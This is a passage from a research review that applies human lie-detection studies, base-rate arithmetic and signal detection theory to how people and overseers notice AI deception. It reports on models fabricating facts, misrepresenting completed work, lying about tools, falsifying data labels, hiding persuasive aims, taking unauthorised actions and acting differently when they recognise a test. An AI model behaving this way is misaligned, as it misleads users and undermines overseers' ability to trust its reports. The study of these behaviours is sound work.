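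Levine illustrates the point with a hypothetical paper that reports 36% accuracy at detecting lies. Any reader can see that this is poor, but a reader who knows the literature can also see that it is implausible, because it is three standard deviations below the usual average and few theories could explain it. A claim can become more or less plausible as a person learns more, so Levine treats judging honesty as a continuing process.

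His distinction suits AI output. A chatbot can produce as many details as a user wants, so their number reveals little, but a user who knows the subject may notice that one of them is impossible. But many people consult chatbots about subjects they don't know, and they are more like the judges who had only the recording.

Information about motives can be even more useful than background facts. Sanchez describes a 2013 experiment by Bond and colleagues in which judges who saw only the speakers' behaviour were 51% accurate. Judges who also knew the speakers' incentives to lie or tell the truth were 76% accurate. Those who knew only the incentives were 97% accurate, so watching the speakers made judges who knew the incentives less accurate.

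Judges can score 97% from incentives only if incentives almost perfectly predict who is lying, which is seldom true outside the experiment. Judges must also know the incentives, and users of a deceptive AI system usually don't. An overseer who can read the system's instructions is more likely to know them, at least when the system's aim comes from those instructions.

### Asking the right questions

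In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*, Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) tested how well skilled interviewers detected deception when they could question the people they were judging. In the first experiment, one expert interviewed 33 people about whether they had cheated and judged every one correctly. In the second, five other experts conducted 89 interviews. They correctly judged whether cheating had occurred in 97.8% of the interviews and who had cheated in 95.5%.

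The researchers then showed recordings of the interviews to students, who could only watch. In the first experiment, 136 students averaged 79.1% accuracy, and the most common score was 100%. In the second, 34 students watched 36 of the interviews and averaged 93.6%.

The students had no more chance to ask questions than other laboratory judges, yet they did far better than the usual 54%. This suggests that ordinary judges do badly largely because the statements they see contain little that distinguishes lies from truths. Some of the improvement may have come from confessions, which leave a viewer with little to judge.

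The experiment with a single expert was a proof of concept, and even a perfect score over 33 interviews is statistically compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 91%. The replication makes luck an unlikely explanation. But the six experts were questioning people about one kind of offence, so their results are weak evidence of how well a typical user would do when questioning a chatbot about any topic.

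Questions can also make lie detection less accurate. In *Diagnostic Utility*, Levine, Blair and Clare report six studies in which small changes to the questions had large effects on accuracy. Well-chosen questions raised it above 70% for both students and experienced judges. Other questions lowered it below chance, presumably because they made honest people sound evasive or gave liars an easy answer.

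Merely asking questions does not help either. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which observers are more likely to believe an answer if they have heard someone question the speaker, even though their accuracy does not improve. If this carries over to chatbots, a user who asks "Are you sure?" and gets a confident reply may trust the answer more without being any better able to tell whether it is true.

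The players at the Italian science festival could ask questions, but they still did not score far above chance. They were not trained interviewers, and because the crime was fictional, they could not check the answers against outside facts.

### Holding back what the interviewer knows

Police interviewers can make liars easier to distinguish from honest people by holding back evidence. *Police officers' use of evidence to elicit admissions* explains that guilty suspects who deny an offence typically contradict evidence they don't know about, whereas innocent suspects tend to say what they know. If the interviewer reveals the evidence at the start, a guilty suspect can invent a story that fits it.

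Suppose a security camera recorded a man entering an office from which a wallet later disappeared. If an interviewer begins by mentioning the recording, the man may say he went in to look for a colleague. If the interviewer first asks where he was that afternoon, an innocent man will probably mention the office, while a thief has a reason to leave it out.

Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, tested the method with 82 police trainees, who each interviewed a mock suspect. Trainees who had learned to use evidence in this way were 85.4% accurate, compared with 56.1% for those who had not. If the groups were equal in size, that is 35 correct judgements out of 41 compared with 23 out of 41. Liars also contradicted the evidence more when their interviewer had learned the method, as expected if it works for the reason its designers propose.

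The untrained trainees spoke to their suspects face to face and still scored about the same as people who watch recordings. This weakens the idea that laboratory rates are low simply because judges can't ask questions.

An overseer of an AI agent could try something similar by asking the agent what it did, and only then revealing that a separate log exists. It is unclear whether this would work, because the method relies on liars guessing what the interviewer knows and shaping their stories to fit. An agent that can already read the log could also make its account match.

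### What these gains depend on

Almost all of these improvements come from experiments in which people were already considering deception. The police trainees were interviewing suspects, the experts were investigating cheating, and the people who watched recordings had to judge each speaker's honesty. The improvements therefore apply only to how often people who are already suspicious recognise a lie, which is the second term of the previous section's product.

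Questioning and strategic interviewing depend most on prior suspicion. Interviewers plan to withhold evidence only if they think the other person may be lying. Levine's advice to investigate first and interview afterwards assumes that someone has decided an investigation is worthwhile.

In truth-default theory, one trigger for suspicion is a conflict between a claim and something the listener knows, so context can prompt doubt without any warning. For example, a pharmacist may start to doubt a chatbot's claim about a drug because the dose is wrong. Blair and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, since they asked all their judges for a verdict.

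People also discover some lies without first suspecting them. Among the 75 students who described a discovered lie in 2018, 8% said that the liar had confessed unprompted, and 36% had learned the truth from a third party, who may have mentioned it by chance. Similarly, someone who runs a chatbot's code because they need the program will notice if it fails, although they may think the failure is a mistake rather than deception.

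### Why both views can be right

Levine developed truth-default theory and helped run many of the studies in this section. He sees no conflict between the theory and the studies. He built the theory around the content of messages in context, whereas earlier theories looked for liars' emotions in their behaviour. He holds that people believe others by default, and that context, good questions and evidence can expose lies once someone uses them.

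Bond and DePaulo also accept that laboratory experiments can mislead in both directions. They write that experiments leave out evidence, but may also understate how readily people believe each other, because judges must reach a verdict.

Whether laboratory rates are too high or too low overall depends on how many lies come to light later:

share of lies eventually caught = share caught at the time + share missed at the time × share of those that later evidence exposes

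By the previous section's rough estimate, people who are not on guard catch about 8% of lies when they are told. For the eventual total to match the laboratory hit rate of about 48%, later evidence would have to expose about 43% of the lies people missed at first (40 of the 92 missed in every 100). The laboratory rate understates the share of lies people eventually catch if later evidence exposes more than that, and overstates it if later evidence exposes less.

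The surveys of discovered lies can't show what percentage of lies are discovered, because they leave out the ones that stayed hidden. The percentage probably varies a great deal with the subject of the lie. An agent's false claim that a program works may fail the first time someone runs it, while a false account of why the agent chose one supplier over another may leave no evidence. Even when a lie is discovered, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

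## The case that no single rate transfers: base rates and context

The previous two views disagree about whether the laboratory figure is too high or too low. A third view is that neither can be right in general, because the figure depends on how many of the messages were lies and how many lies the judges expected. If either changes, the same judges with the same skill will get a different score.

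### The Park–Levine model

The argument starts from the veracity effect, an idea that Levine credits to Hee Sun Park, then a master's student. If people are right about 61% of truths and only 47% of lies, their overall accuracy must depend on how many of each they hear. In 2001, Park and Levine expressed this as a formula:

accuracy = (hit rate × base rate) + (correct-truth rate × (1 − base rate))

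The correct-truth rate is the share of honest messages that people judge honest, or 100% minus the false-alarm rate. With Bond and DePaulo's rounded figures, accuracy is 61% when nobody lies and falls linearly to 47% when everybody does. The well-known 54% figure is the accuracy when half the messages are lies.

The formula is a weighted average, so it always holds arithmetically. The empirical claim is that the two rates stay the same when the mix of messages changes. If judges noticed that almost everyone was honest and stopped looking for lies, both rates would change and the line would no longer be straight.

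Levine, Kim, Park and Hughes tested the model in 2006, and Levine reports that accuracy changed with the base rate in a predictable straight line. That left open whether the same would happen in conversation, where people can react to each other. Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of honest messages in three interactive experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants, reported in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*. In all three, accuracy rose in a straight line with that share, both for people who took part in the conversation and for people who only watched. The average correlation was 0.61, so the share of honest messages alone accounted for more than a third of the variation in accuracy.

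Burgoon objected in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison* (2015) that the experiments were not a valid test of her interpersonal deception theory against the model. The theory holds that people sense whether others are being honest, and that interaction affects how well they do so. She cited data in which people's judgements rose and fell with the deceptiveness of what they heard. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory* replied that studies had repeatedly found people insensitive to others' honesty, whatever the medium.

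Even if Burgoon is right about sensitivity, the base rate can still matter. The slope of the line depends on the gap between a judge's accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies, and a fairly perceptive judge who leans towards belief still has such a gap. Only a judge equally accurate on both would get the same score whatever the mix of truths and lies.

*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*, Levine and Kim Serota's 2025 reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, examines truth bias, the veracity effect and the consequences of the usual even split between truths and lies. Nearly nine in ten of the groups in that data judged equal numbers of each, so almost all the evidence comes from a single base rate. Hundreds of results fall close to 54% partly because experimenters kept choosing the same mix, so their consistency is not purely evidence of a stable human ability. Levine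 concludes more generally that findings about accuracy "do not generalize across base-rates".

### What happens when lies are rare

Suppose a person judges 10,000 messages, of which 100 are lies, as well as the average laboratory participant. The person catches 47 of the 100 lies, correctly believes 6,039 (61%) of the 9,900 honest messages, and wrongly calls the other 3,861 deceptive. Accuracy is (47 + 6,039) / 10,000, or about 61%.

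The table repeats the calculation for other base rates, always with 10,000 messages.

| Base rate | Lies | Lies caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,350 | 1,950 | 54.0% | 54.7% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 470 | 3,510 | 59.6% | 11.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 47 | 3,861 | 60.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 5 | 3,896 | 61.0% | 0.1% |

As lies become rarer, accuracy improves and the person still catches 47 of every hundred lies, but each accusation is less likely to be correct. With an even split of lies and truths, slightly more than half of the accusations are correct. When one message in a hundred is a lie, one accusation in 83 is correct.

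A judge who believes every message catches no lies, yet is 99% accurate when 1% of messages are lies. On these figures, that judge is more accurate than the laboratory judge whenever fewer than about 45% of messages are lies.

The formula only partly supports the third view. It shows that accuracy doesn't transfer between settings, but the catch rate corresponds to the hit rate, which stays at 47% in the model however rare lies become. Showing that the hit rate doesn't transfer either would require evidence that people judge differently when lies are rare.

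### What happens when judges become trusting

They almost certainly would. Nobody could do a job that involved investigating 3,861 honest messages to find 47 lies, and colleagues would soon stop listening to the accusations. A person in that position would raise the criterion and demand more evidence before accusing anyone. (People searching for other kinds of rare target also miss more of them, a problem that affects trained overseers too.)

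Signal detection theory can estimate what this would cost. The calculation uses the earlier formula for d', holding sensitivity fixed and lowering the false-alarm rate from 39% to 1%:

1. In the laboratory, z(0.47) = −0.075 and z(0.39) = −0.279.
2. Sensitivity is the difference: d' = −0.075 − (−0.279) = 0.204. (This is a little below the average of 0.24 given earlier, partly because the two rates are rounded.)
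3. A false-alarm rate of 1% corresponds to z(0.01) = −2.326.
4. With the same sensitivity, z(hit rate) = −2.326 + 0.204 = −2.122.
5. The share of a normal curve below −2.122 is about 1.7%, which is the new hit rate.

So a person who can tell lies from truths as well as the average participant, but flags only 1% of honest messages as lies, catches about 2% of lies instead of 47%. Among the 10,000 messages, that person would raise 99 false alarms and probably catch one or two lies, yet accuracy would rise to 98%.

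A less extreme shift is also costly. If the person accuses one honest message in ten, the hit rate is about 14%.

The 1% false-alarm rate in this calculation is illustrative, since nobody has measured how often people accuse honest AI systems in ordinary use. The calculation also assumes laboratory sensitivity, which might differ from sensitivity in deployment. The background information described in the previous section raised d' to about 1.35, and at that sensitivity a judge with the same 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 16% of lies.

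The most doubtful assumption is that the impressions left by lies and by truths follow normal curves of equal width. Levine explains the 54% figure differently. He thinks most people lie well, and a few very bad liars, who usually give themselves away, raise the average slightly above chance. In a simple version of his idea, some lies are obvious to everyone and the rest look exactly like truths. About 13% of lies would have to be obvious to produce a hit rate of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 39%. A judge trusting enough to have a 1% false-alarm rate would still catch all of those, so the hit rate would be about 14%, eight times the figure from the normal curves.

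Both models fit the laboratory averages equally well, because those averages come from judges who accuse freely. The models' predictions differ only for cautious judges, whom the experiments seldom observe. Which model fits AI better depends on whether a few deceptive outputs are blatant, such as a report that claims success directly above an error message, or all of them are hard to tell from honest output. Under either model, a cautious judge catches far fewer lies than the laboratory rate suggests.

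### Street's adaptive lie detector

The calculation's result holds if people adjust to their setting. Street (2015) argues in *ALIED* that they do, and that the truth bias is one such adjustment.

Street divides the information a listener can use into two kinds. Individuating information concerns the particular statement, such as a confession that it is false or the amount of detail it contains. Context-general information applies across many statements, such as a belief that people are mostly honest or that salespeople often lie. Listeners rely on individuating information when it is good and on context when it isn't. Since liars rarely give clear signs, listeners mostly have to rely on context. Most people tell the truth in daily life, so believing a speaker there is a sensible guess.

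A sensible guess about whether someone is lying should depend on the situation. Street points out that police officers, who expect suspects to lie to them, tend to judge statements false. He also cites an experiment he ran with Richardson, in which people who could answer "unsure" showed less truth bias than people who had to choose between "truth" and "lie". This suggests that some "truth" answers in laboratory studies are guesses by people who would rather not give a verdict.

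Outside the laboratory, nobody forces that choice. But a user who is unsure about a chatbot's answer still has to decide whether to act on it, and acting on it has the same consequences whether or not the user believes it.

Street proposes changing the Park–Levine model to account for people's expectations. When people expect honesty, accuracy should rise with the share of honest messages, as the original model predicts; when they expect lies, it should rise with the share of lies. A hypothetical judge with the usual rates reversed would correctly identify 61% of lies and 47% of truths. If 1% of messages were lies, this judge's overall accuracy would be only 47%, well below the ordinary judge's, but the judge would catch more of the lies. Street expects the revised model to work less well when individuating information is strong, because people then have less need to guess.

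His account also explains why laboratory rates might mislead. The accuracy of a guess based on context depends on how closely the listener's expectations match how often people really lie. Participants are used to a mostly honest world, but half the statements in the laboratory are false, so their expectations don't fit. An overseer could make the opposite mistake by applying the suspicion appropriate to a deception test during routine review.

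Street acknowledges that his account doesn't specify how people combine several pieces of contextual information, such as a friend's good reputation and a warning that someone in the room is lying. It also has trouble explaining the incentives experiment in the previous section, where watching the speakers made judges less accurate even though they already had a nearly perfect clue. Street answers that both the incentives and the speakers' behaviour are individuating information, and that he makes no claims about how people choose between such clues. This keeps the theory consistent with the experiment but leaves a large part of lie detection unexplained.

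### How truth-default theory responds

Street mainly disputes the idea that people believe by default. He objects that truth-default theory has an open-ended list of triggers, so its supporters can call anything that leads someone to judge a statement a lie a trigger after the fact. He also cites experiments in which suspicious people judged statements false just as often when a second task distracted them. He argues that if belief were the default and disbelief took extra effort, the distraction should have made them more likely to believe the statements.

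Levine holds that suspicion takes "activation and cognitive effort", so the theories conflict directly on this point. But on his theory, experiments like the ones Street cites only show how people decide after a researcher's question has made them consider deception, while the default concerns what happens before that.

Levine also denies that the default is rigid. He thinks the hard part is being suspicious in the right places, which is close to Street's position. But Levine reports that participants in his research have always judged more than half of messages honest, and Street concedes that making people suspicious sometimes weakens the truth bias without reversing it.

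Levine and Street later compared their theories in a joint paper, *Lie–truth judgments* (2024). Much of their disagreement arises because they describe different stages of the process. Street's evidence makes it unlikely that people who are judging a statement's honesty always start by believing it. But it provides little evidence about whether they would have judged its honesty unprompted, and Clare's thought-listing experiments suggest that they usually would not.

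For AI, both theories predict that users who mostly get honest answers will trust the next one. They differ on people who have come to expect deception. Street would expect them to lean towards disbelief and so reject many honest answers too, while Levine would more often expect them to keep trusting, but less than usual.

### How often deployed models deceive

To apply any of this to AI, we need an estimate of how often deployed systems deceive people. The most direct public figures come from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations, including several kinds of misbehaviour that mislead the user.

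The researchers sampled around 700,000 GPT-5.4 replies from the second and third weeks after the model's release in March 2026. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each reply. It could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which sometimes shows that a false statement was deliberate. The table shows how many replies per 100,000 the grader flagged in some of the categories, with the figures for an earlier model, GPT-5.2.

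| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting what work it completed | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Using a browser tool as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 |

The four most common categories add up to about 1.0% of GPT-5.4's replies, or 0.7% without fabricated facts, many of which are probably errors rather than deception. Any reply that falls into two categories is counted twice, so the true totals may be lower. The 1% base rate in the worked examples is therefore a reasonable, if slightly high, round number for this kind of use.

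A low rate per reply can still affect most regular users. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools at a rate of 206.8 per 100,000 replies, or roughly one in 480. If those lies were spread evenly, someone who received 20 replies a day would get one about every 24 days.

AI deception is surely uneven across uses. A model can only lie about its tools when tools come up, so people who ask it to search or run code must see more of these lies than people who ask it to write poems. Human lying is uneven too. Levine notes that a few prolific liars tell most lies, so the average number of lies per day is a poor description of almost anyone.

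The grader has the same problem with rare events as a human judge. Suppose 200 replies in 100,000 are deceptive, and the grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags one honest reply in a thousand. About 100 of its 300 flags would then be wrong. Williams and colleagues validated their graders but warn that the graders may be imperfect. They also note that spotting deception often depends on the model's reasoning openly revealing its intent, so the grader may miss deception that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

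The figures also leave out much of the work that overseers check. The sample came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

A base rate measured in one month may also be wrong the next, even for a single product. Lying about tools was three times as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. For many categories, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI was changing the models' instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation.

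Developers want to know these rates before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, included estimates from a simulation. The company took real conversations with GPT-5.2, removed the last reply, had GPT-5.4 write a new one, and graded the results. OpenAI used the estimates mainly to check that deception hadn't become much more common, and later findings by Williams and colleagues justified that caution. Such forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but even an improved version of the simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for the calculator trick, when the real rate was 35.2.

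Coding agents seem to misbehave more often, though the evidence is less direct. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex. An automated monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.62% of tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 19.46% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged misbehaviour at the higher severity levels in only 0.063% and 0.135% of tasks, respectively.

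These rates cover more than deception. The monitor's categories also include searching for passwords and getting around restrictions, and most of the serious examples OpenAI describes involve unauthorised actions. But the company gives overstated confidence and exaggerated success as typical low-severity cases, and both can mislead a reviewer. If even a tenth of the low-severity flags for Astra involved deception, the base rate of deception would be 1.4% of tasks. The simulation may also have affected the model's behaviour, since Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original employee traffic.

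Tests designed to provoke deception produce much more varied rates. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) measures deception by seven models on software engineering tasks. In one type of task, a model faces conflicting requirements and may mislead the user about how it handled them. GPT-5.5 misled the user in 2.50% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 3.33%. In the other type, the user openly asks for help deceiving someone else. GPT-5.5 helped in 44.17% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in none. Only the tasks with conflicting requirements measure deception of the user, and their design makes such deception more likely than in ordinary work.

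Models given the same task can deceive at very different rates. In a simulated research project run by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. When the instructions explained the harm that false labels would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. Apollo cautions that Astra often recognised that it was being tested, so its low rate is not strong evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

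OpenAI says it chose the tasks in its coding deception tests to elicit dishonesty, and doesn't expect the results to match rates in real use. Such tests are useful for comparing models, but the researcher's design determines how common deception is, as it does in lie-detection experiments that use equal numbers of lies and truths. An organisation that wants the base rate for its own AI system has to measure it on its own work, and measure it again whenever the model or the work changes.

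## Does a forewarning change how much AI deception people notice?

Four recent experiments on AI deception differ in what the researchers told participants, from nothing about deception to the exact number of deceivers. In the two that compared levels of warning, people noticed two to three times as much deception with a prominent warning as with a weak one or none. Truth-default theory predicts that warnings increase detection, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret because some of the warnings also showed people where to look, and because the researchers measured noticing in different ways.

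### Players who knew that one chatbot might lie

The players in the Italian festival game had more warning than almost any user gets, since their only task was to find a deceiver they knew was there. They still picked the right chatbot in just 56.6% of games.

Asking more questions did not help. Candussio and colleagues found that players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time. In 37% of games, the player accused a chatbot directly, for instance by telling it that it was lying. Players were right in 50.6% of those games, compared with 60.2% of the others. The accusers may already have made up their minds, and an accusation also gives a deceptive chatbot the chance to deny it convincingly. Players who asked about specific facts, such as timestamps and access logs, were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for those who didn't. Both differences could be due to chance,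 but neither approach appeared to help.

The useful clues were in the style of the replies. The deceptive chatbot asked the player an average of 0.36 questions per reply, compared with 0.12 for the honest one, and used hedging words such as "perhaps" in 29.8% of replies, against 16.6%. The statistical model that identified the deceiver in 75.6% of games relied mostly on these two habits. Simply choosing the chatbot that wrote fewer words would have been right in 60.8% of games.

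The comparison with the statistical model is somewhat unfair to the players, because Candussio and colleagues fitted the model to games whose answers they knew, whereas players learned the answer only after choosing. But the model's success shows that the replies contained evidence. The players missed most of it even though they were on guard, so they needed more than suspicion to know what to look for.

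### Why 56.6% and 8.6% cannot be compared directly

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave people far less reason to be suspicious. Each of the 303 participants, recruited online, used an AI agent for three tasks, such as choosing between job applicants, answering email or planning a trip. The researchers had tampered with the agent's source material, memory or tools so that its output would mislead the user, for example by skewing the applicant rankings. A tutorial encouraged participants to concentrate on the task as they normally would.

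Participants later reported whether they had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" about the agent's output. Those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start answered "Yes" or "Unsure" 8.6% of the time.

Most of the gap between the festival players' 56.6% and the other experiment's 8.6% comes from guessing, so it doesn't show that a warning makes people more than six times as likely to notice deception. Festival players had to choose which of two chatbots was deceptive, so even those with no idea would be right about half the time. In the other experiment, people who noticed nothing could answer "No", which counted as a miss.

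There is a standard way to remove the lucky guesses. Suppose that a share k of players know which chatbot is deceptive and that everyone else in effect tosses a coin:

share correct = k + (1 − k)/2

Solving for k gives 2 × (share correct) − 1. In percentages, that is 2 × 56.6 − 100 = 13.2%.

This estimate is imprecise. With 415 games, the true share of correct choices could plausibly be from 52% to 61%, which puts the corrected figure between about 4% and 23%, a range that includes the 8.6%.

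The same arithmetic also works in reverse. If 8.6% of people had known the answer and the rest had guessed between two options, 8.6 + 91.4/2 = 54.3% would have been right, about the same as the 54% found in research on human lies. Changing the form of the question could therefore make an alarming rate look typical, even if people noticed no more deception.

Even after the correction, the two figures measure different things. The 13.2% is an estimate of how many players knew which chatbot was the deceiver. The 8.6% includes anyone who thought something might be odd, even if it had nothing to do with the tampering, and only 2.7% correctly described what had gone wrong. The correction also assumes that each player either knew the answer or had no idea. Under signal detection theory, many players would instead have had a slight hunch that was right a little more often than not.

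The experiments also used different models, tasks and kinds of participant. To measure the effect of a warning, researchers have to vary only the warning.

### What stronger warnings added

Li and colleagues tested three kinds of warning. One group saw a disclaimer once, at the start. Another saw an icon and a short reminder next to every reply. For the third group, a dialog box interrupted the work when the agent produced suspicious output, and the user had to acknowledge it before continuing. People noticed something 8.6% of the time with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminders and 25.0% with the interruptions.

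No group worked without any warning. The disclaimer came close to that, however, since only 24% of the people who received it noticed it.

The paper is inconsistent about how many people were in each group. Its text gives 101, 103 and 99, while its tables give 183, 60 and 60. The tables' sizes fit the results better, because they reproduce the overall noticing rate of 14.1%, whereas the text's sizes would make it 17.8%. The rates also seem to be shares of tasks, not of people. The disclaimer group's rate was 8.6%, which matches 47 of its 549 tasks but no whole number of its 183 people. On this reading, people noticed something in 47 of 549 tasks with the disclaimer, 36 of 180 with reminders and 45 of 180 with interruptions. This would also explain how 85 of the 303 participants (28%) could have noticed something when the overall rate was 14.1%, since each person did three tasks.

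The paper describes random assignment to groups of similar size, so if the groups really were this uneven, it is unclear how the researchers assigned people to them. The rise from 8.6% to 20.0% is too large to be chance, but it could partly reflect differences between the groups. The further rise to 25.0% could easily be chance.

The disclaimer is the closest thing in these experiments to a pure warning, because it appeared next to every reply and gave no hint about which one to doubt. The interruption appeared only when something was wrong, so users had less to detect themselves. It also seems to have helped them understand what they noticed. Users correctly described the problem in 17.2% of tasks with interruptions, compared with 2.7% with the disclaimer. When they noticed something, they were right about what it was roughly two-thirds of the time with interruptions and one-third with the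 disclaimer.

Interruptions helped more when people could easily check the agent's work. In the cover-letter task, where users could reread the letter, the share of people who noticed the deception rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with interruptions. In the web-search task, it rose from 9.8% to 50%. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for travel planning and from 9.3% to 15% for email, where users had more details to compare. These figures are rough because the interruption group had only about 20 people per task, but they fit the evidence that people catch human lies mainly by checking content against what they know.

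Every agent in the experiment had been compromised, so there is no false-alarm rate to show whether the reminders helped people tell misleading output from honest output or just made them more willing to say that something looked odd. Warnings about human liars mostly make people more willing to report suspicion. Counting "Unsure" as noticing makes the problem worse, because a reminder that AI output can be risky gives people a good reason to feel unsure.

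### Whether technical expertise helped

Li and colleagues also report that people with advanced IT or coding skills noticed less than other participants, which they call the "Expert's Paradox". The rates were 6.8% for specialists against 9.6% for others with the disclaimer, 18.4% against 21.5% with reminders, and 22.2% against 26.5% with interruptions. In one of the two coding tasks, specialists noticed nothing, while others noticed something 8.1% of the time. They suggest that specialists focus on whether the output is good and assume the agent produced it honestly.

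The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a paradox is thin. Across the three groups, specialists noticed something in about 12% of tasks and other participants in about 15%, a gap that chance could easily produce. It is safer to conclude that the experiment gives no sign that technical expertise helped. People with postgraduate degrees did clearly worse than those with less education (4.6% against 10.7%), but the researchers tested ten such characteristics, and some will show a difference by chance.

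Participants were also poor judges of their own abilities. Those who were highly confident that they could spot problems in AI output noticed something 8.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the less confident. An organisation therefore cannot find its best reviewers by asking people how confident they are.

### Noticing and identifying as separate steps

Noticing that something is wrong is a separate step from working out what it is, and an experiment with a shopping assistant measured both. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive afterwards. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to an agent running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

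On the search page and in one chatbot group, the sponsored books were simply listed first. In the other three chatbot groups, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose those books. One of these groups received no warning. Another read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each one. For the last group, the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

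After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who had noticed some then picked the products they thought the system favoured. The detection score is the percentage of their picks that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| Group | Reported bias | Picks that were sponsored | Detection score | Chose a sponsored book |
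|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% | 22.4% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% | 26.8% |
| Persuasive chatbot, no warning | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% | 61.2% |
| Persuasive chatbot, warning and labels | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% | 55.5% |
| Persuasive chatbot, told to hide it | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% | 40.7% |

The detection score is roughly the product of the two columns before it. For people who had no warning:

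22.3% × 80.1% = 17.9%

Out of 1,000 people, 223 would report bias and 777 would not. The 223 people's picks would be about as accurate as if 179 of them had identified the sponsored books perfectly and the other 44 had failed. By this count, nearly 95% of the failures would come from people not reporting bias, rather than from people reporting it but misidentifying the sponsored books.

The warning and labels also mainly affected the first step. The share of people who reported bias rose from 22.3% to 39.9%, while the accuracy of their picks rose from 80.1% to 87.3%, which was not a significant difference.

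This fits truth-default theory, which says that people usually miss deception because they don't suspect it. Players in the festival game, like participants in other forewarned studies, had been warned about deception, so the game mainly measured how well they could detect it once they were suspicious.

People did well at the second step in the shop and badly in the game, probably because the shoppers who reported bias were not a random sample. Many will have noticed it because the chatbot's promotion was unusually blatant in their conversation, so they could also tell which book it was promoting. The festival players became suspicious because of the rules of the game, whether or not they had seen any evidence.

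A success rate from people whom researchers made suspicious is therefore a poor guide to how well people do when they become suspicious on their own. The rough estimate for human lies assumed that people consider honesty for 17.7% of messages and recognise 47.6% of the lies among them, which means they catch about 8% of all lies. Replacing the 47.6% with the shoppers' 80% would raise the result to about 14%, and people would still miss most lies because they hadn't considered whether the message was honest.

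### Reluctance or inability

Some of the people who reported no bias may have had faint doubts that they didn't consider strong enough to mention. Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The neutral chatbot can stand in for an honest one, although it did list the sponsored books first. About 10.7% of its users reported bias, which serves as an approximate false-alarm rate. For the persuasive chatbot without a warning, this gives:

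d' = z(0.223) − z(0.107) = −0.76 − (−1.24) = 0.48

This sensitivity is about the same as that of the two invented judges in the first section, and twice the average in research on human lies. The criterion (c) is 1.00, so the shoppers needed a lot of evidence before they would report bias. Judge B had similar sensitivity but caught 68% of lies by accusing people far more readily. Despite their low detection rate, the shoppers could tell promotion from neutral advice a little, but they seldom had enough evidence to report it.

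When the researchers told the agent to hide its aim, d' fell to 0.19, and people reported bias at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the rate for the neutral chatbot. Concealment also reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7%, but that was still well above the 26.8% for the neutral chatbot.

The same calculation isn't possible for the people who received a warning, because none of them used a neutral chatbot. More people reported bias after the warning, but some of them might have done so whatever the chatbot said.

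### Warnings that came with labels

The rise from 17.9% to 35.1% also doesn't isolate the effect of the warning, because everyone who received the warning also saw the labels showing which products the chatbot was promoting. These participants had in effect already seen the answer to the question the researchers asked later.

Given the labels, 35.1% is surprisingly low. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but did not connect them with the advice they were getting. Some participants may also have reasonably thought that an openly labelled promotion is not a "bias". Strictly speaking, a disclosed promotion is not deceptive, so the figure is better read as a measure of how many people recognised the promotion.

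The warning and labels did not significantly change how many people picked a sponsored book (55.5% with them, 61.2% without). The researchers later told everyone which books were sponsored and let them swap their book for a dollar. In the group that had seen the labels, the share who kept their book fell by five points, just as it did in the other persuasion groups. People apparently learned something from this explanation that they had not taken in from the labels.

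More specific disclosure may work better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that named a chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden aims during the conversation. Among 488 people seeking advice, those who used it shifted their beliefs 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those without it. This result measures how well people resisted manipulation, not whether they noticed it, and the interface, like the labels, did the detecting for them.

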